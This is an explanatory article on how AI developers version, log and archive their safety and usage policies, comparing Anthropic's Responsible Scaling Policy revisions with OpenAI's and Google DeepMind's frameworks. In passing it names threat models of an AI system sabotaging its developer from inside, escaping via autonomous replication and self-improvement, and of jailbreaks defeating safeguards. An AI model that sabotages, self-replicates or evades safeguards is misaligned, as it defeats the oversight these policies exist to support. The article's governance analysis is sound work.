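# How AI developers version their policies, log changes and keep earlier texts

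## What is a policy change record, and what does each part of it show?

A policy change record consists of the version numbers, dates, lists of changes, marked-up copies and earlier texts that let a reader work out how a published policy has changed. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish policies on how they test their models for danger, what customers may do with them and how the models should behave, and they revise these policies often. In *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how twelve developers revise such policies, Zhu found that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued nine versions of its main safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The list of changes at the foot of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has fourteen entries since February 2021. Anyone who relies on such a policy needs to know what it commits the company to today and whether it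 used to commit the company to something else.

### Four kinds of document and their readers

A safety framework is a developer's policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Each sets capability thresholds, commits the developer to testing whether a model has crossed one, and specifies what happens if it has. Regulators, auditors and the public read these frameworks to learn what a developer has promised. Zhu points out that an auditor who works from the current text alone takes every unnoticed change as the new baseline.

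A usage policy sets the rules for customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to people who use its apps, businesses that build on its models, customers who access the models through cloud providers, and end users of other companies' products that contain Claude. OpenAI warns that people who break its rules may lose access. A business whose product complies with the current rules therefore needs to hear of a new prohibition before it takes effect.

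A model specification sets out how a developer wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the main audience for its Model Spec is human: the company's staff, users, outside developers, researchers and policymakers. They can use the text to tell whether a puzzling answer is a bug or intended behaviour. OpenAI also argues that publishing the rules constrains changes to them, because any change must then be explicit. This argument holds only if earlier versions are kept. If a company overwrites the page and keeps no old copy, only people who remember the old wording can tell what changed.

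Developers also make commitments on ordinary web pages, for instance about safety testing or privacy, and people act on those too. In 2024, staff at the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it loosens its data practices and tells consumers only through a surreptitious, retroactive amendment to its terms or privacy policy. They were concerned about consumers who had already handed over data under the earlier promise. The warning covers privacy commitments, and it is less clear how far the same reasoning would apply to a promise to test models for danger.

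### The parts of a record

A version is one fixed text of a policy, identified by a number or a date. Its effective date is the day it starts to apply, which may be later than the day it is published. For example, OpenAI logged its latest usage-policy revision on 21 October 2026 and applied it from 20 November. The date on a model specification is a weaker guide to when models follow it. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead, so its models may not yet follow a new version on the day it is published.

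A changelog is a dated list in which the developer describes each revision in its own words. The practice comes from software, where Keep a Changelog (2026), a set of conventions for programmers, defines it as a curated list of the notable changes in each version, so someone has to decide which changes are notable. A redline is a copy of the new text that marks every addition and deletion against the old one, which leaves less to judgement. A diff is a software-generated comparison of two texts, line by line or word by word, and anyone who has both texts can make one. In the public collections of Open Terms Archive, an open-source project that tracks the terms of online services, deleted words appear in red and added words in green.

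An archived version is the full earlier text of a policy, kept where the public can still read it. For example, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) is still online, with a notice that a newer document has replaced it. A silent edit is a substantive change that a developer makes to a public policy without recording or announcing it.

Zhu offers a workable test for whether a change is "of substance". A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what consequence follows. Rewording that leaves a commitment just as strong, reorganising the text and correcting typing errors do not count.

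### One added word

A hypothetical developer's safety page contains the sentence "We test every model before release." On 3 March the company changes it to "We test every major model before release." The sentence still reads as a promise to test, but the company may now release a model untested if it does not regard that model as major, and the page does not define the word. The promise might no longer cover a small model or a modest update to an existing one. The edit weakens the commitment, and it is material on Zhu's criteria because it changes the commitment's scope.

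How much of this a reader can discover depends on what the developer keeps. If a page carries only a stamp such as "Last updated 3 March", the reader learns that something changed, but not whether it was a whole rule or a comma. Each new stamp also replaces the one before, so a reader who last visited in January cannot tell whether the page has been revised once or five times since. For example, one copy of an OpenAI help page, OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026), is stamped "Updated: 23 days ago", and a later copy, OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), is stamped "Updated: 22 hours ago". Between the two, OpenAI changed the title and put the notice into the past tense. Those changes were harmless, but a reader could not have learned that from the stamp. Once a reader saves the page, "22 hours ago" also no longer identifies a date.

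A version number adds a little information. If the page moves from version 2.0 to version 2.1, the reader knows that an earlier text existed and differed, and that an article quoting version 2.0 may be out of date. The small step suggests a small revision, but the developer chose the number, and adding one word looks minor by most measures even if it matters. The number is also reliable only if the developer changes it whenever the text changes. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with altered text at the same address or under the same version label. Most of the alterations were trivial, such as the corrected spelling of a contributor's surname. But a replacement file for Meta's Frontier AI Framework from early 2025, still labelled version 1.1, lacks the words "most advanced" and "match or" in the statement of what the framework covers, so models that match the frontier without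 exceeding it are no longer in scope.

A reader of the invented page learns roughly where to look from the changelog line "Clarified scope". But the word "clarified" is misleading, because it suggests that the commitment means what it always meant. In Zhu's coding scheme, a change is announced if someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment changed in this direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment, or its class, without giving the direction or the substance. "Clarified scope" partially announces the change at best, and in a long policy it might not do even that, since Zhu requires a mention specific enough to locate the commitment. Real entries can be just as vague. OpenAI's entry for 10 January 2024 describes its usage policies as updated "to be clearer" and more specific to each service. GNU's *Change Log Concepts and Conventions*,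 guidance from a long-running free-software project, starts from the observation that people can already see the current version and want an explanation of how the earlier one differed. A line such as "Until 3 March we tested every model; we now test only those we class as major" would give them that explanation.

A redline shows exactly which words changed, so the reader can see that "major" was added without relying on anyone's summary. It doesn't show that this addition matters more than the other marked changes around it. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced in full, a 2026 update to Anthropic's framework, six of the fifteen marked passages were editorial and the other nine produced five material changes. A redline also doesn't show whether a change narrows or widens a commitment. A reader can quickly work out that "major" narrows a promise to test, but it may take an expert to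 judge the effect of redefining a capability threshold.

With the archived old text, readers can run their own diff and check the changelog and redline against it. This takes more work because readers must first suspect a change and then find the right two versions, and the old text doesn't include the reason for the edit. But without it, readers have to trust the developer, even when the changelog is careful. Zhu ran into this problem with Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its main safety policy. The changelog described four versions, but the three earlier texts were no longer available on the site that hosts the document.

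### Seven tests

The gaps in the example can be turned into seven questions to put to any policy page.

1. Does the version carry a date? If the invented developer released a small model untested on 1 March, it broke its promise. If it did so on 5 March, it may not have. Without a date nobody can tell the two cases apart, and where publication and effect fall on different days, a reader needs both.

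2. Can the public still read the old text? A journalist's quotation or a customer's memory is weak evidence of what a page used to contain.

3. Does the record show the exact change? A redline does this. So does a link to a diff, which Keep a Changelog recommends for each version.

4. Does the developer give a reason? The company might explain that it no longer tests models too weak to be dangerous, or that testing was delaying releases. The added word is the same in both cases, and readers would judge it very differently.

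5. Does notice come before the change takes effect? Customers can then adapt or object. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026), a preliminary study of four large online platforms, sorts changes into those with at least 30 days' notice, those with less, and those with none.

6. Does the developer notify readers? A notice on the page reaches only the people who visit it. OpenAI offers a form for those who want to hear of usage-policy updates, and Anthropic offers emails about changes to its usage policy and several other terms. Such direct notice has been uncommon on the wider web. Of the privacy policies that *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) examined for the year 2021, 73% contained a statement about changes, and only 22% of those promised a personal notice.

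7. Does anyone besides the developer hold a copy? The software that Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts* describes fetches a policy page several times a day, saves a snapshot, strips out menus and advertising, and records a new version if the remaining text has changed. A University of Bremen collection on Open Terms Archive has checked 56 documents from 12 providers of generative AI twice a day since 11 November 2025. Older texts depend on other collections: fourteen of the files in Zhu's study came from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of saved web pages.

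Some of these tests matter more than others. The invented company could email every customer a month ahead, with a dated notice saying that it was clarifying the scope of its testing commitment to reflect current practice. It would then pass the tests for dates, reasons, notice and notification without revealing the change involving the word "major". Only the old text or an exact comparison would show that change. An outside copy matters most when the developer supplies neither, or when a reader has reason to doubt what it supplies.

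### Unrecorded, unannounced and badly described edits

An edit is unrecorded when the developer overwrites the page, adds no changelog entry, gives the text no new version label and keeps no public copy of the old text. Only someone who saved the earlier page can then prove that the policy once promised more. The company may still tell customers about an unrecorded edit, for example by email. If it gives no notice and the edit changes the policy's substance, the edit is silent in the strict sense.

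Other edits are recorded but not announced. The developer dates the new version and archives the old text, perhaps with a redline, but tells nobody. The change is there for anyone who looks, though most people have no reason to. The Open Terms Archive study makes a related distinction between changes that a platform communicated only through the policy document and changes with no notification even there. It places LinkedIn's October 2025 ban on political advertising in the first group, and a change to LinkedIn's privacy policy on the use of data for AI training in the second. These groups describe only what platforms told their users, and a platform may keep or discard old texts in either case.

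A badly described edit is harder to spot, because the record looks complete. The developer publishes a new version, logs it and may even announce it, but readers can't learn from the description what changed. An entry that says only "Clarified scope" is one example. A detailed changelog that leaves out the one entry that matters can do more damage. Keep a Changelog warns that readers treat a changelog as the full picture, so one that covers only some changes can mislead as much as having none. Developers can fix this with a redline, or with an entry that puts the old commitment beside the new one, but not with more notifications.

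Zhu uses "silent" more broadly, for any material change that the developer's own account does not identify, whatever the motive. Many of the changes Zhu counts as silent were badly described but occurred between numbered versions that are both public, so a reader can find them by comparing the texts. Meta's replaced file comes much closer to a silent edit in the strict sense. A high rate of silent revision on Zhu's measure is therefore evidence that developers describe their changes poorly, but does not by itself show that they hide the earlier texts.

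## How does Anthropic record changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy?

Anthropic records changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy in three places: a list of current and prior versions, a dated log on the same web page, and a changelog at the back of each PDF. It also keeps the earlier versions online, so readers can check its descriptions of the changes against the texts themselves.

### The list, the log and the changelog

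The version list is the simplest of the three. As of the policy page's 26 May 2026 update, it included all eight versions issued by then, with an effective date for each and a redline for four (Anthropic, 2026).

The dated log below the list covers more than new versions. In the entry for 10 February 2026, for example, Anthropic explained why it was publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that the model did not cross the relevant threshold.

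The changelog in each PDF is cumulative. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest known version, has nine entries going back to 2023. Because each PDF reprints the older entries, a reader can check whether Anthropic has rewritten them. The entry for version 2.0 has changed only trivially since the PDF of version 2.1: "Board of Directors" became "Board", and "4x" became "4×".

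Anthropic sometimes describes the same revision differently in the policy's PDF and on its web page, so readers need both. For version 2.0, Anthropic explained in the PDF that it was moving from testing models every three months to every six because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. On the web page, it added that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit, one of four lapses it disclosed there. For version 2.1, Anthropic mentioned only in the PDF that it had dropped a promise to define the next safety level in advance. In April 2026, it said that it would log all further changes in both places.

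| Version | Effective date | Main change | Redline on the page, 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | No earlier text to compare |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Overhauled the thresholds, tests and safeguards | No |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold and split the AI research threshold in two | No |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from a security standard | Yes |
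| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; introduced Risk Reports (regular public assessments of the company's models) and a Frontier Safety Roadmap (public safety goals) | No |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefined the AI research threshold and stated that the company remains free to pause | Yes |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, request external reviews and approve the reviewers | Yes |
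| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Yes |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again and limited who receives unredacted Risk Reports | Issued after this copy |

Anthropic published redlines more regularly in 2026. When the reference site Longterm Wiki saved a copy of the policy page on 20 March, only version 2.2 had one. Each of the three versions that Anthropic issued in April and May came with a redline, but a copy of the page from July still offered none for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Anthropic also revised the policy more often. Thirteen months passed between versions 1.0 and 2.0, whereas the company issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

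Anthropic's servers hold two different PDFs of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), both labelled version 2.1. One lists the changelog on its contents page and has a stray link to a Google Docs file in the section on thresholds. The other has neither. These differences are trivial, but they mean that a citation to "version 2.1" does not identify which file was read.

### The promise to publish and log changes

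Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) commits the company to updating the public text "before any changes take effect" and recording "any differences from the prior draft" in a changelog. Both commitments date from October 2024.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* loosened the rule on when the company must publish changes. In it, Anthropic promises to share a new text "prior to or on its effective date", so it can publish a revision and apply it on the same day. It still promises to record the differences. It also promises to keep the current version on its website. Anthropic keeps earlier versions online too, but the policy doesn't require this, although some laws now impose their own duties to publish changes.

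The older wording was still in force when Anthropic adopted version 3.0. The company announced the rewrite on 24 February 2026 and made it effective the same day, which meets the older promise only if a few hours' notice counts as "before". The log entries for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 also have the same dates as the versions. Readers therefore learn of a change on the day it takes effect and have no chance to object beforehand.

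Anthropic also did poorly at keeping its promise to log differences in version 3.0. The changelog entry has two sentences, one calling the update a comprehensive rewrite and the other linking to a summary elsewhere. It lists no differences, so it also omits the new wording of the promise to publish and log them. Anthropic has written fuller entries for every version since.

### The footnote in version 2.2

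Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) changed a footnote to the ASL-3 Security Standard. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) was the stricter set of safeguards that Anthropic required once a model crossed certain danger thresholds. The security standard was meant to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft by attackers other than states. The possible thieves included Anthropic's own staff, and the footnote limited how far the company had to guard against them.

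The old footnote explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, so it did not exclude an employee acting alone, however skilled. The new footnote excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or compromised by a state. The standard then covered only "basic" insider risk, meaning the risk from people without even temporary access to the systems that process model weights.

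On the policy page Anthropic called this "a minor revision", gave the old and new exclusions and referred readers to the PDF for details. The changelog there contains the reasons, which differ for the two thresholds that triggered the standard:

- **Weapons.** A model crossed this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across the board, than from theft. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model, so they did not affect the risk much.
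- **AI research.** A model crossed this threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company argued that the main danger here was sabotage by the AI system from inside the company, which does not generally depend on anyone stealing the weights.

On 22 May 2025, eight days after the revision, Anthropic announced that it was activating its ASL-3 safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the company had quietly weakened its security requirements just before it had to meet them. Greenblatt doubted that the change was minor, because outsiders did not know how many employees had access to systems that process model weights. If most technical staff did, the standard no longer covered the people best placed to steal a model. Greenblatt also rejected the reasoning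 behind the change, arguing that criminals often break into a company by hijacking an employee's access, and that a stolen model that can automate research could help less careful developers catch up.

Anthropic's published case for the change is the changelog entry, which came out before the objection and so does not answer it directly. The argument is fairly convincing for the weapons threshold but weaker for the research threshold, because Anthropic had specifically required the ASL-3 Security Standard for models that crossed the research threshold. If theft of those models matters little, it is unclear why the policy required protection against it.

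The timing matters because, if Anthropic had missed the standard, the policy would have required it to find interim measures that gave the same level of assurance or, failing that, delete the model's weights. A narrower standard is easier to meet, but the timing does not show that Anthropic would have failed the old one, and outsiders have no good way to tell.

Anthropic logged the edit thoroughly, with a new version number and date, a redline, a description on the policy page and an explanation in the PDF. It did much less to announce the change. The ASL-3 safeguards had their own news post, but readers had to visit the policy page to see the entry about the footnote. "Quietly" is therefore a fair description of the publicity, though the edit was not silent, because anyone who looked could find it.

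The word "minor" is harder to defend, because the revision changed whom the standard protects against and, under Zhu's criteria, any change of scope is material. The size of the change depends on how many employees had the relevant access. The log entry also does not define "insiders", and readers have since disagreed about whether the exclusion covers employees of the data-centre companies that host Anthropic's models.

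### Why the version 3.0 rewrite has no redline

A redline works well when most of the old text remains in the new version, as it does after a change to a single footnote. In a rewrite, few passages match, so the redline is close to the whole old document struck out, followed by the whole new one. If the company moves and rewords a commitment, the redline shows a deletion in one place and an unconnected addition in another.

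The commitment to pause training is a good example. In version 2.1, in a section on restricting deployment and scaling, Anthropic promised to pause training if a new model matched one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not yet in place. Version 3.0 has no such section. The closest match is an appendix about competitors, where Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations:

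- It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs.

A reader has to match these passages by subject to work out what changed. The trigger used to depend on what the model could do and now also depends on what competitors are doing.

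Even this comparison can mislead, because the old commitment was less firm than the main text suggested. In a footnote to version 2.1, Anthropic had already reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the rewrite, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic similarly wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but that people could easily get the impression that it had bound itself.

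Some of the policy's smaller deletions are easy to miss among the larger ones. In version 2.1 Anthropic promised to run exercises for emergencies, such as having to pause training, and to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the basic ASL-2 protections. Neither promise is in the governance section of version 3.0 or anywhere in version 3.4. Anthropic may have moved these duties to other documents, since it now handles some regulatory requirements separately, but the changelog contains no pointer to them. Versions 2.1 and 3.0 do share, word for word, a paragraph promising not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns.

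Anthropic could have listed the main differences without a redline, as it did for version 2.0, which was also a major overhaul. The changelog entry for that version has eleven headed items, several of which give both the old rule and the new one. But the headings can understate a change. Under one that begins with "Clarified", Anthropic disclosed that it had removed its ASL-2 security standard's commitment to protect against two kinds of attack.

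For version 3.0, the company relied on its announcement, in which Anthropic (2026) set out to discuss "some of the thinking behind the changes" rather than list them. In the introduction to the current policy, Anthropic does explain the central change. It used to commit to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

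Outside readers have also compared the versions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from a research organisation that studies AI governance, covers how the new policy works, what has changed and what GovAI thinks of it. GovAI thought that the Roadmap and Risk Reports would increase transparency, although both still rely largely on the company's own reporting. It worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their commitments. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice. An analyst can group changes by subject, which a redline can't, but has to decide which changes matter, so two careful readers might produce different lists. They can settle such disagreements only because Anthropic left the earlier versions online.

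The archive also lets readers compare versions published far apart. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In version 3.4, the term refers to the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. No changelog entry mentions the new definition. The examples are now far more extreme, but the practical effect is uncertain because the policy's thresholds have their own definitions.

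### What the entries since version 3.0 include and omit

Anthropic released version 3.1 about five weeks after the rewrite. On the policy page, it described two "minor updates" made after readers pointed out unclear language. One clarified what it means for AI to double the rate of progress, and the other made explicit that the company may pause development even when the policy does not require it. Anthropic said neither significantly changed the substance of the policy. It also mentioned "a number of smaller edits for style and clarity" but did not specify them.

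In the PDF changelog, Anthropic listed a third change, to "how we use internal feedback on Risk Reports". It also acknowledged that redefining progress involved "some substantive changes", although it considered the revision as a whole mostly a clarification.

A redline, or a direct comparison of versions 3.0 and 3.1, shows that the extra change removed the requirement for separate reviewers. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to give comprehensive feedback on each Risk Report. In version 3.1, Anthropic promises only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", and adds that it may use the feedback to improve the report.

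This change is material by Zhu's criteria because it alters who has to act. Readers of the web log alone would not learn of it. The changelog would show them that a rule about feedback had changed, but probably not that it had become weaker. The practical difference may be small if Anthropic still asks people who did not write the report to review it.

The record is much better on the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic has redefined several times. In version 2.1 a model crossed the higher of two such thresholds if it could lead to two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Anthropic measured progress by the growth in effective training compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with gains in efficiency. It estimated normal growth from 2018 to early 2024 by multiplying three yearly factors:

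4.2 (computing power) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35

At a growth rate of 35 times a year, two years of growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000 times. Version 3.0 reduced the test to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. This could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive, which does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1.

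Version 3.4 addressed another case, in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress slow down and the overall rate stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which it intends to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. In the changelog entry, Anthropic explains this reasoning and concedes that the threshold has been difficult to define in practice.

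The entry for version 3.3 is much less informative. Anthropic wrote that it had revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", which doesn't make clear whether the new threshold is easier or harder to cross. It also wrote that the update "refines" its approach to the model-specific analyses it publishes between Risk Reports.

Versions 3.1 and 3.4 differ substantially on when Anthropic must report risks from models used only inside the company. Version 3.1 required Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days if such a model posed significant new risks under any of the policy's thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.4, only risks from misaligned AI and automated research trigger this duty for internal models. The same narrowing applies to the internal models that regular Risk Reports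 must cover. Anthropic may have had a good reason, since outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, although they might steal it. But none of the changelog entries for versions 3.2 to 3.4 mentions that weapons risks from internal models no longer trigger either requirement.

The changelog entry for version 3.4 lists five numbered changes, one of which states both the old rule and the new one. Anthropic must now share fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance. It explained that some information is sensitive enough to need tighter control as the company grows. Readers can tell from the changelog alone that fewer employees can now check the public version against the full one.

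### Linked documents with their own histories

The rewrite moved some of Anthropic's plans into documents that can change without a new version of the policy. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals for improving the company's safeguards. Anthropic does not regard these goals as hard commitments, but the policy requires it to report whether it meets each one and to set new ones when it does. Anthropic also says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it. It promises to keep past Roadmaps available but makes no such promise for past versions of the policy.

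Anthropic replaces goals as it meets them. By April 2026 it had launched the ambitious research projects it had planned, so it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the work. It had also completed an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards.

Anthropic keeps the old wording of completed or meaningfully modified goals on a separate page, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). One goal, set in February 2026, was to develop by 1 January 2027 an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched or exceeded the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic recorded the goal as completed on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October. Because the original text is still available, a reader can see that the goal covered safeguards against both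 chemical and biological weapons, while Anthropic described a comparison with bug bounties only for its biological-weapons safeguards, so the test may not have covered the whole goal.

New plans can also appear in the Roadmap first. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the Roadmap's 19 October version includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development. Someone who tracked only the scaling policy's version numbers could miss it. Readers can also catch up through Risk Reports. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the scaling policy since the previous report, with separate headings for the two revised thresholds, coverage dates, redactions and governance.

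Anthropic's public record is less complete for its policy on reporting noncompliance, which governs how staff can report suspected breaches of the scaling policy and how the company protects them from retaliation. Anthropic released an update internally in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March. The update added reporting channels, let employees make informal inquiries about possible violations, and brought the document into line with version 3.0 of the scaling policy. The copy of the policy page that Longterm Wiki saved on 20 March still linked to a file dated 4 December 2025, so for several weeks the public could read only the older text while staff had the new one. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its log entry, but its list of prior versions covers only the scaling policy, so it omits the December text.

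## How do other developers record changes to their safety frameworks?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each include a changelog in the latest known version of their safety framework. Neither company supplies a redline, as Anthropic now does, and neither promises in its framework to log future changes. Both changelogs omit or obscure changes that weaken a commitment, so readers have to compare the old and new texts to find them. Google DeepMind makes this easy by linking to every earlier version, but OpenAI does not link to its old text. Much less is known about the records of Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

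### The records side by side

| Developer and framework | Latest known version | List of changes | Redline | Earlier text on the developer's site | Did the new file replace the old one at the same address? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | Yes, 12 items | None supplied | No link from version 2; not established whether the old file is still online | No, separate files |
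| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Yes, six items; only dates for older versions | None supplied | Yes, versions 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | No, separate files |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Version 1.1, early 2025; later versions not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Altered text under the same version label; address not established |
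| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | A 2025 text, still in use in April 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was still in force more than a year after its release. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. It said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI had promised to review the older framework, and potentially update it, at least once a year. It did not promise to publish the result if a review led to no changes, so the absence of a new version doesn't show whether the review took place.

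The latest version of Google DeepMind's framework is easier to confirm. Rijo reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (23 September 2026) that version 3.1 was still the newest one the company listed. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against a type of threshold that version 3.1 introduced.

The entry for Meta rests on the altered file that Zhu found. The entry for xAI rests on its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which assesses the model under a framework that the company cites as a 2025 document. The company still called itself xAI on that card in April 2026, and it is not established whether it has since changed its name or revised the framework. A gap in the table does not mean that a company keeps no records. Other developers also have such policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*,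 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with them when Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2.

### OpenAI's April 2025 revision

The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), is dated 18 December 2023. Version 2 replaced it sixteen months later and was the first to include a changelog. OpenAI introduced the changelog's twelve items with "Key changes include", so it did not present the list as complete. OpenAI announced Version 2 on the day of its release in a blog post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

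The table below sets these two accounts beside the texts on six subjects.

| Subject | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Changelog | Blog post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A tracked category, with thresholds that could block a release | Outside the framework | Stated | Stated |
| Safety drills | Recommended at least once a year | No commitment | "Deprioritize safety drills" | Not mentioned |
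| Outside audits | Independent auditors will check test results and safeguards | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| When to test | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it | Not mentioned | "more frequent testing" |
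| Testing fine-tuned models | Yes, with versions trained further for each kind of misuse | A version that rarely refuses; further training where the expected access calls for it, for example if OpenAI will release the weights | "more detail" on methods | Not mentioned |
| Weaker safeguards at a rival | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, under conditions | Presented as a clarification | Stated |

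OpenAI was most open about persuasion. In the beta, persuasion was one of four tracked risk categories, in which OpenAI rated its models from low to critical. A model reached "high" if its content could be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI thought could dramatically affect elections. OpenAI could not release such a model until safeguards had reduced the risk to "medium". It used a hypothetical model with high persuasion risk to illustrate the whole process, from the first test result to the board's chance to overrule the decision.

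OpenAI stated in both the changelog and the blog post that it would now handle persuasion outside the framework. It named the Model Spec, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse as substitutes. The change was also widely visible, since Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) put it in the headline. The change counts as announced under Zhu's criteria.

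The beta had a rule for withholding a model that was too persuasive, but neither account makes clear that this rule was lost. OpenAI describes the three substitutes as ways to shape how a model behaves and what customers do with it, and doesn't mention any rule on whether to release the model.

OpenAI explained in the body of version 2 that persuasion risks did not fit the framework's criteria. The framework now covers only "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The beta had the same financial figure but referred to the severe harm or death of "many individuals". OpenAI did not log this change, although it helps explain why a manipulated election might no longer fall under the framework.

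The changelog also links to an outdated version of the Model Spec's rules on persuasion, from May 2024, while the body of the framework links to the February 2025 version. Because OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, readers also have to follow the histories of several other documents to learn how the company handles it. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk tiers, but the Preparedness Framework has no known later revision that could point readers to it.

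OpenAI was less open about some other changes. It dropped the promise of independent audits without an entry. The beta said that audits would happen, although the company's own Safety Advisory Group would decide how often. Version 2 lets OpenAI decide whether a release warrants outside testing at all. This is a material change by Zhu's criteria because the obligation is weaker.

The rule on when to test changed in a similar way. The beta set a doubling of effective computing power as the trigger for testing. This was meant to catch dangers that may emerge during training, long before the company proposes to release a model. In the blog post, OpenAI emphasised automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases. It may well run more tests than before, but outsiders no longer have a fixed trigger to check it against.

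OpenAI's reason for another change is hard to reconcile with the old text. It removed the ratings "low" and "medium" because, according to the changelog, they "were not operationally involved" in its work. Yet under the beta, it could release only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. OpenAI could reply that its decisions depended on the boundary between medium and high, and that it kept the "high" threshold. The more important change is that OpenAI now has to judge that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, instead of needing an acceptable score for the safeguarded model. It disclosed this seven items further down, where it called the old practice of repeating capability tests on the safeguarded model flawed. Readers have to combine the two entries to understand the new rule.

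Readers also have to look beyond the changelog to see how OpenAI changed its treatment of autonomous models. The beta tracked whether a model could survive and replicate without human help, and a model that could do so reached the "critical" level, at which OpenAI had to reduce the risk before developing it further. Version 2 moves this ability to a new group of research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting such thresholds. The changelog presents the group as an addition. Only in a box in the body of the document does OpenAI explain that it used to track autonomous replication and moved it because it did not yet understand the threat well enough.

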